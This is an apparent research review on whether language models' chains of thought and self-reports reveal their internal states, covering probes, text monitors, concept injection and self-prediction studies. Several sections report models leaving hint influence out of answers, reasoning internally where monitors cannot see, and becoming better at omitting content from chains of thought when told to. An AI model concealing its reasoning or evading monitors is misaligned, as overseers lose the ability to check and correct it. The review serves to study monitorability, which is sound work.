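Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, referred to it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, which gave the models little reason to mention the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of these references.

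Finally, planted hints are a severe test because the model only has to copy a letter to use one, which needs no written steps. An observer is usually more interested in whether the text shows how and when the model reached its own conclusion.

### Three readings of one chain of thought

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find when a model's answer is settled and compare that with when a reader could tell. They tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general exam covering 57 subjects, has questions that mostly need recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that mostly need several steps of reasoning.

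They cut each chain of thought at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from what came before the cut.

**A probe.** An ordinary linear probe, which sees a single token's activations in one layer, predicted R1's final answer on the recall questions only 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which of the tokens so far to look at. In its simplest form it computes

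α_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

score_k = v_k · Σ_t α_t h_t

where h_t holds the activations at token t, and q and v_k are learned lists of numbers, with one v_k for each option. This probe reached 88%, averaged over all cutting points. The same probe trained on random labels got 28%, which suggests that it reads the answer from the activations and doesn't work it out for itself.

To force an answer, the researchers ended the reasoning at the cut, inserted the start of an answer, and read the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. This method needs no training, but the observer must be able to insert text into the model's output and see its token probabilities.

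Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as a text monitor. It read the question and the model's reasoning so far, then named the option the model seemed likely to choose. If the text gave no clear sign, the monitor was supposed to reply "N/A".

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor became as accurate only later. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's probability for option B was above 90% before the first step and hardly changed.

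On the science questions, all three methods started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call this pattern genuine reasoning and the first pattern performative reasoning.

### What 0.417 measures

To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose. If P(t) is the probe's accuracy after a fraction t of the reasoning and M(t) is the monitor's, their performativity rate is the average of

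|P′(t) − M′(t)|

over the length of the reasoning.

| | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, science questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 is a difference between slopes, not a lead of 42 percentage points. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 while the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.90. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.40, although the probe's lead shrinks from 45 points to 5. If the probe went from 0.60 to 0.90 and the monitor from 0.30 to 0.60, the rate would be zero, even though the probe was 30 points ahead throughout. A rate near zero therefore means that the text and the activations became informative at the same speed, not that they were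 equally informative.

The contrast between easy and hard questions holds mostly for R1. GPT-OSS kept about half of its rate on the science questions. The researchers trained their probes only on recall questions, and the GPT-OSS probe transferred poorly, with 51% accuracy on the science questions compared with 68% for R1's. Poor transfer can't be the whole explanation, though, because the forced answers, which require no training, give nearly the same result.

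The monitor's instructions also account for part of the gap. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. This was sensible, since they wanted to know what the reasoning revealed. But an outsider could answer the question and predict that the model will give the same answer. R1 got 90% of the MMLU questions right in Young's test, so an equally accurate second model would agree with it at least 80% of the time without reading its reasoning. On easy questions, then, an outsider can often predict the early answer, but the text doesn't show that the model has already settled on it.

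Boppana and colleagues attribute this to how developers train reasoning models. Training rewards a right final answer, so it favours reasoning that is relevant and mostly true. It doesn't reward the model for stopping once it is sure, or for stating that it is sure. This explanation seems right, and it makes "theater" a rather loaded word for reasoning that continues after the model is sure.

Results from smaller models fit the same account. The team ran the recall questions on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on R1's outputs. The smaller the model, the less its probe could predict at the start and the smaller the probe's lead over the monitor. A small model may have to work out an answer that R1 can recall from memory, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the question.

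### When the model changes its mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If R1 wrote such remarks while its probe showed consistently high confidence, readers would have reason to distrust them. To test this, Boppana and colleagues selected the 215 of 522 responses to recall questions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Gemini then marked every step where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered.

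These remarks appeared in 2.0% of the steps in R1's confident responses and 4.5% of the steps in its other responses. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. The paper's abstract states that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, which is much too strong for a ratio of about two to one. If a randomly chosen step of an R1 response contains one of these remarks, the probability that the probe wavered rises from 59% to about 76%, which makes the remark useful evidence but far from proof.

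The timing is even less clear. When the probe's reading on R1 jumped by 20 points on a recall question, the model was about twice as likely as usual to reconsider within the next ten steps. The science questions showed no such link. The results also changed substantially when the researchers varied the window or the size of the jump, and they conclude that there is no simple local relationship between jumps and reconsideration.

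In one case, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line used Python 2 syntax, and the probability the probe gave to the option that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

### Stopping early

If a probe can read the answer long before the reasoning ends, the rest of the text may be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's answer. A 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions, and an 80% threshold saved 50% on the science questions. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that got 90% right would drop to about 87%.

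The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% and 30%, with "similar accuracy". The researchers don't explain the difference, which may come from using other thresholds. The 68% and 50% figures are easier to use because they come with a stated loss of accuracy.

Early stopping relies on the probe being well calibrated, but the probe was overconfident for GPT-OSS on the science questions. Anyone who wants to use early stopping on a new kind of question would need to check the probe's calibration there first.

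### A readable answer and a settled decision

R1 may not have decided on its answer when the probe could read it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may instead be picking up the option that the model is about to mention. Reasoning that compares several options names them one after another. Just before each name appears, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it.

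They tested this on artificial puzzles with several named candidates, of which one is right. In each chain of thought they found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before it had ever named the right one, and took the activations at the token just before. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer. With K candidates, guessing gets the final answer right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that merely learned to avoid the right one would score 1/(K − 1). They subtract these baselines:

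gap = [accuracy on next name − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name scored 0.966 against an average baseline of 0.234, and the probe for the final answer scored 0.221 against an average baseline of 0.186. The first probe's margin over its baseline was 0.70 larger than the second's. For Llama-3.1-8B, this difference was 0.575. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Qwen's probe scored 0.18 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.39 four tokens before and 0.86 one token before.

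This is a good warning about method. A researcher who measured only the final answer, and only at the last moment, would get a score of 0.86 and might take it as evidence of a belief. But it's weaker as an objection to *Reasoning Theater*, because these models need to reason to solve the puzzles. Llama got 18% without written reasoning, which is chance, and 51% with it, so it probably hadn't worked out the final answer at the point where the probe tested for it. The puzzles belong with what Boppana and colleagues call hard questions, where they also found little to read early on.

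Han and colleagues then ran the comparison in a setting closer to *Reasoning Theater*, and the order reversed. They tested Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU questions, using an attention probe over the whole chain so far. Even at positions where the next option to appear was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe also beat its baseline by 40 points before the model had referred to any option. Part of the final-answer probe's advantage is unsurprising, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next option keeps changing.

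Another of their results helps show whether a probe detects more than the right answer to an easy question. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12% of the time. An outsider who solved the question would have predicted the right answer. These figures include positions late in the reasoning, when the text may have given the model's answer away, but they are good evidence that the probe tracks this model's conclusion.

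Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, since the model, the task and the probe all differed between the two experiments. They tried to run both models on both tasks, but some of the probes failed to train. They rightly don't treat those failures as evidence that the activations lack the information.

The objection about upcoming words also doesn't apply to the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater*, because that method elicits the model's answer directly. But a forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop reasoning at that point, which isn't the same as a decision. An experienced observer might predict a jury's verdict after the opening statements and be right 90% of the time. The trial would still matter, because the evidence would decide the other 10% of cases. Similarly, on the Python question, the probe assigned 90% probability to the wrong answer, and further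 reasoning overturned it.

So the probe's confidence is best read as a forecast of the model's final answer. To show that the model has already decided, a researcher would have to change the early state, let the model continue reasoning, and see whether the final answer changes. Han and colleagues tried this by nudging the activations, but even a nudge at the point where the model writes its answer changed none of 400 answers, so the method failed its own check. They then replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The next name changed to the new candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, about as rarely as with no swap. They treat this result as exploratory. The claim that the model has already decided may still hold in some settings, since they also cite Cox and colleagues, who found answers that a model had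 committed to before its reasoning and steered them by altering activations.

### How much reasoning models still need to write

Written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the value of reading it depends partly on what models can do without it. The easy questions in *Reasoning Theater* are those R1 could answer without writing out any reasoning, and better models will be able to answer more questions that way.

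Researchers measure this by making models answer with no written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models and 43 benchmarks. With 50% reliability, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The study's abstract, as published by the research training programme MATS, forecasts more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

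Progress since then looks faster. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No model that the institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable with the three minutes for GPT-5.5, because they come from competition maths and the GPT-5.5 figure comes from a broad mix of tasks. But a rise from 6 to 40 minutes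 within a single series is nearly three doublings.

Wang, Low and colleagues looked for the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without writing when the base model, the one that developers have trained only to predict text, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token:

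perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token))

where the sum runs over N tokens of held-out text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These steps look small, but a model that predicts text better has learned to do more of the work inside its layers. That is also what developers want from pretraining, so they can't easily avoid this side effect.

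draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. A correlation across models is weak evidence on its own, because nearly everything about models improves from one generation to the next. Some changes to a model's architecture also help, according to Wang, Low and colleagues, and draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly.

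Models' ability to leave things out of their reasoning is changing too. In March 2026 OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what their chains of thought showed. 凤凰网科技 reports that by December the UK institute had found recent models better at omitting particular content when told to, though they rarely kept it up over tens of thousands of words. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase models' control over their chains of thought.

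Both measures describe what a model can do, not what it does by default, and Wang, Low and colleagues call them imperfect proxies. The UK institute tested models that were explicitly told to leave something out, and gives no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use. In Young's hint test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek-R1 (89.9% against 74.8%), and Qwen3.5-27B more often than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% against 56.3%). Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a more capable model doesn't have to be less open about what influenced it.

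Training can also make written reasoning more informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, had described readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train for it directly, just as they train models to behave well. The researchers first took models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because training had compressed it, and restored much of what a monitor could learn from it. On models without such damage, the method made behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks, both from the text and with probes on the activations. However, a model whose behaviour is easier to predict doesn't necessarily show what it knows in its reasoning. It could still go through four options three times before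 giving an answer that a probe could read at the start.

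## Asking a model about its own internal states

An observer who distrusts a model's chain of thought could ask the model directly about its internal states. Chatbots answer such questions fluently, but they learned to write from text that includes people's descriptions of their own minds, so a model could give a convincing account of its internal states without having any access to them.

An accurate self-report isn't enough to show introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If developers trained it to say that, it would say so whatever was inside it. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore also requires grounding, meaning that the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a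 different report. This influence must also occur inside the network, not through the model's earlier outputs. A model that infers from its own strange replies that a user has manipulated it is using evidence available to any reader of the conversation.

This last condition is close to what philosophers call privileged access. You know whether you're hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or your words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) adapts the idea to language models. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can get the fact from its internal states, while someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can't reliably work it out. The access is privileged only relative to that observer, not to one who has the weights.

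Aoki and colleagues describe a case that fails this test. Earlier researchers had found that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. But when other researchers asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model that read the same text guessed the temperature just as well.

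A model's report about its internal state can be accurate without being grounded in that state. Gemma's stated confidence is grounded, because changing its stored evaluation of an answer changes the rating it gives. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals from their own activations, and although the reports normally matched the signals, they mostly failed to follow when the researchers altered a signal. The models had apparently learned to infer the signal from something that usually accompanied it. Training on altered signals fixed most of the problem.

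### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by setting two models the same task. They asked a model what it would do if it received a certain prompt, for example what the second character of its reply would be, or whether it would pick the option that makes more money. The model had to answer at once, without written reasoning. The experiment went as follows:

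1. Record how Llama 3.1 70B behaves on many prompts, and fine-tune it on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour.
3. Ask both to predict Llama's behaviour on kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%.

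A further experiment tested whether a model's predictions about itself track its current behaviour. The researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour.

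Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", it could work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then answer "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always giving the most common answer.

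The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour that matters more to users, changing an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

These results are good evidence of privileged access, but that access is rather useless. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can query the model can give it the original prompt and see what it does.

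### Judgements of grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, got the opposite result with models that nobody had trained to describe themselves. Like Chen and Jumelet, they used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They measured a model's preference both by the probabilities it gives to the sentences and by the probabilities it gives to the answers "1" and "2" when asked which sentence is better English, averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model's answers depend on its own sentence probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

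The researchers tested 21 open models, including copies of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They analysed the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to reveal an advantage. The models did well on the task whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a nearly identical model. An experiment on which of two words better continues a text gave the same result, even for random strings of words with no right answer.

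The statistical test can miss cases where a model reads its own probabilities, because it looks for an advantage of the model itself beyond what its similarity to other models predicts. Suppose that a model's answers are a noisy readout of its own probabilities and nothing else, and that the two correlate at 0.20. The answers would then correlate at 0.20 × ρ with another model's probabilities, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. That gives 0.18 for a very similar model (ρ = 0.9) and 0.10 for a less similar one (ρ = 0.5). These values lie on a straight line that reaches 0.20 at ρ = 1, the model itself, so the test would find no advantage after allowing for similarity.

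The data don't fit this picture either. Distantly related models matched the answers better than expected from their similarity, so the answers probably draw on knowledge of grammar that all the models share. The conclusion that models don't use their own probabilities here seems right, though the test could have missed some cases where they do.

Binder's and Song's studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before fine-tuning, Binder's models also predicted their own behaviour about as poorly as always guessing the most common answer would. Song and colleagues object that Binder compared quite different models, so one model may have predicted the other less accurately because the two were too dissimilar. A model very similar to Llama, trained on Llama's behaviour, might have predicted that behaviour almost as well as Llama did.

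In *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), models predicted their own behaviour slightly better than other models predicted it, without any fine-tuning (p = 0.021). The same objection applies here, because the other models weren't close relatives.

### Injecting a concept

In these experiments the researchers never touched the states that the models described. Lindsey did, by writing a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. To represent the concept of bread, he asked Claude to talk about bread and recorded the activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words:

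v_bread = a_bread − average(a_other words)

The remaining list of numbers, called a concept vector, represents what is special about bread. While the model processes a different text, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

h ← h + α · v_bread

Here α is the strength of the injection. The text is the same with and without the injection, so a reader of the conversation cannot detect it.

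The question has to be indirect. If Lindsey had asked what the model was thinking about, it might have begun "I am thinking about" and then written "bread" because injecting that concept made the word more probable, without having to notice anything. Lindsey instead told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and identified the right concept, with the claim of detection coming before any mention of the concept.

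Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. A reported detection is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to report one. Suppose an observer knows that half of the trials contain an injection. If the model reports and names an injected concept, the observer can be almost certain that there was an injection. Otherwise, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or 44%.

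In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made the model ramble about the concept and eventually produce garbled text. In successful trials, the model often added that the thought felt intrusive or artificial. Lindsey warns that it may have made up this description, since the experiment verifies only that the model noticed an injection and named the concept correctly.

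Lindsey tested whether injections just push the model towards saying yes, and found that they didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims a detection to get a chance to talk about the concept. It still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The result did depend on explaining the set-up to the model. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept.

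"Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (Lindsey, 2025) describes a case where a model seems to use its earlier activations without being told to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also added a vector for "bread" to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. This suggests that the model checks its earlier states to decide whether it intended something, and that someone who can alter those states can mislead it.

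Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models that Lindsey tested, but the results don't cover the much stronger models Anthropic has released since.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In Lindsey's scoring, the model has to notice the injection and name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that these are separate abilities and that only the noticing is introspective. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. Qwen reported 53.9% of the injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer.

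Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the concept the researchers had injected. Of 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it seems to fall back on a default. The model also named the concept correctly much less often if the researchers stopped the injection before it began its reply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess. The right guesses come mainly from the injection itself, which makes the concept's name more probable. They compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's theory that people often invent explanations for what goes on in their minds.

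They also found a bias towards yes that Lindsey's control questions wouldn't catch. With an injection at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the better layers, it still said yes to the original question more often than to any of these other questions, so the bias probably explains only part of the effect.

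In small models, a bias towards answering yes may explain the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards yes by almost the same amount whatever the question. The shifts on the question about injections and on a factual question whose answer was no had a correlation of 0.999. The paper suggests asking the model which of several sentences the researchers altered, since a general lean towards yes doesn't help with that.

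### A strange prompt or an altered state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Lindsey's experiment meets the condition of privileged access, but deny that some other tests do. In one of these, Ji-An and colleagues compute a label from the model's activations as it reads a sentence such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The model sees labelled example sentences and has to predict the label for a new one. It does this well, which looks like knowledge of its own activations.

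But the labels came from a probe that distinguishes wrong acts from acceptable ones, so a model could succeed by judging the act. Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels instead. The new labels still depended on the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

Another test asked models to predict how strongly they believed a fact after reading a contradiction, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. The measure of belief had three levels, and Llama 3 70B predicted its own level for the true answer with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier got 50%, although it saw only the representations of the words "France" and "Rome" from before the network had processed them. A predictor can therefore do as well as the model on this test without using the model's internal states, though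 this doesn't prove that the model ignored them.

Aoki and colleagues designed a test that avoids such clues. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score from a probe on its activations, and its only instruction was to raise that score. Nothing in the text showed what the probe measured. Some of the four models produced statistically significant effects in some settings, but these were small and inconsistent. In the main example, with a probe for positive sentiment, the measured sentiment rose whether the researchers rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or gave random scores.

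Singh and colleagues raise a different problem with Lindsey's experiment. Each trial is either an ordinary run or an injection, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A model could pass by noticing only that something was unusual. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt opens with lines such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" but nobody touches the activations. Of the five open models they tested, four frequently mistook this prompt for an injection, and the fifth, Qwen 2.5 72B, almost never reported an injection at all.

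The table gives some of the results from their appendix, as the share of trials in which each model reported an injection.

| Model and answers on offer | Nothing done | Real injection | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, injection or nothing | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, injection or nothing | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, injection or nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
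| Llama 3.1 70B, with prompt manipulation as a third answer | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the strange prompt as after a real injection. But the first three rows are a slightly unfair test. If the only choices are "injected thought" and "nothing", and the prompt has just told the model to be obsessed with olives, "injected thought" isn't an unreasonable answer.

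The third answer rules out that explanation, and the models still did badly. Llama 3.1 70B called 37.6% of the real injections prompt manipulation, almost as many as it identified correctly. I still consider this row a weak success, because the model reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after the strange prompt. But with another wording of the question, the same model was close to chance.

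The researchers also chose the injection layer differently. For each model, they used the layer at which it detected injections most accurately, which was always between layers 2 and 8. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and Lindsey's effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Activations in the earliest layers still mostly represent the words of the prompt, so adding a concept there may resemble changing the words, and it's not so surprising that a model can't tell the two apart.

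Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard, which no current test meets. They think introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state. A simple rule that triggers the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would report injections reliably, but nobody would call that introspection. This argument seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants to learn about the model from its outputs, because reliable reports are useful however they are produced. The gaslight result is the bigger problem for that person, since it means the reports don't show what triggered them.

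### Inside the detector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey worked on, comes closest to answering this criticism, though it is slightly older than the criticism. It traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to it, and different concepts activate different features. These features suppress a common set of later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no.

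Injecting a vector does more than push the model towards answering yes. If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both lead to a detection. But among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both opposite directions led to a detection in 23.3% of cases.

The ability appears during post-training. Before that stage, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But post-training also seems to suppress the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

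None of this rules out the explanation that Singh and colleagues prefer. A set of features that responds to disturbances in many directions is roughly what we would expect from a general detector of unusual states. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma the obsessive prompt and checking whether the same features respond.

Other experiments test whether a model can identify where an injection happened, which it can't work out from the text. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions and found that the network uses separate parts to decide whether to report a position and to tell the positions apart.

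Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined the difficulty of this task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one, and asked which one it was. The fully pretrained model, before any post-training, answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. This score is less impressive given that the injected vector was four times as large as a typical activation. Very early in training, when the model itself was still guessing, a linear probe on a later layer identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

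So a large injection leaves traces throughout the network, which makes it easy for a model to detect. An ordinary doubt or motive probably leaves a much fainter trace. The experiment also shows that a model without post-training can report an injection when asked where it was. Such models may therefore fail on yes-or-no questions because of how they answer, not because they lack access to the injection.

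### Hidden preferences

Injections are artificial. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about something that a model had learned in training, using a method that Plunkett had developed with other colleagues. They invented 100 characters with random preferences and trained Qwen3 models to choose on their behalf. Each character has five weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of a product, and prefers the option with the higher value of

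U(x) = Σ p_i · x_i

where x_i is the attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that Gregor Samsa, buying a washing machine, has a weight of −100 on noise and −40 on price. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores −20 − 36 = −56. A loud, cheap one with noise 0.7 and price 0.3 scores −70 − 12 = −82, so he takes the quiet one if the other attributes are equal.

The researchers gave the model only pairs of products and the right choice, never the weights. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't guess them from common sense. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute. They also used its choices to estimate the weights it applied. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights the model reports and the weights it uses.

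After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind Qwen3-32B's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the character's true weights, but the faithfulness of its self-reports was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report their preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, which the researchers can't explain.

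They think that the change depends on where the model stores the preferences. During training, the preferences moved five or six layers earlier, perhaps to a place where the parts of the model that put things into words can reach them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all of its layers. Its reports became much more faithful.

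### Telling faithful reporters apart

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to recognise a faithful model without checking its report. They froze the models from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and added adapters, which are small sets of new weights, to each. Each adapter learned the preferences of one new character. After filtering, they had 32 pairs of adapters. In each pair, both models chose well, but only the one built on the step-3,000 model reported faithfully.

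For every part of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. This gives two lists of scores, a and b, which they compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if a part's importance for one task is unrelated to its importance for the other. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the most important layer was the 38th for both tasks. In the unfaithful ones, it was the 38th for reports and the 49th for choices, so the reports relied most on a different part of the model than the choices they described.

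The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Faithful models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence of grounding because it shows that the same weights influence both the model's choice and its description of that choice.

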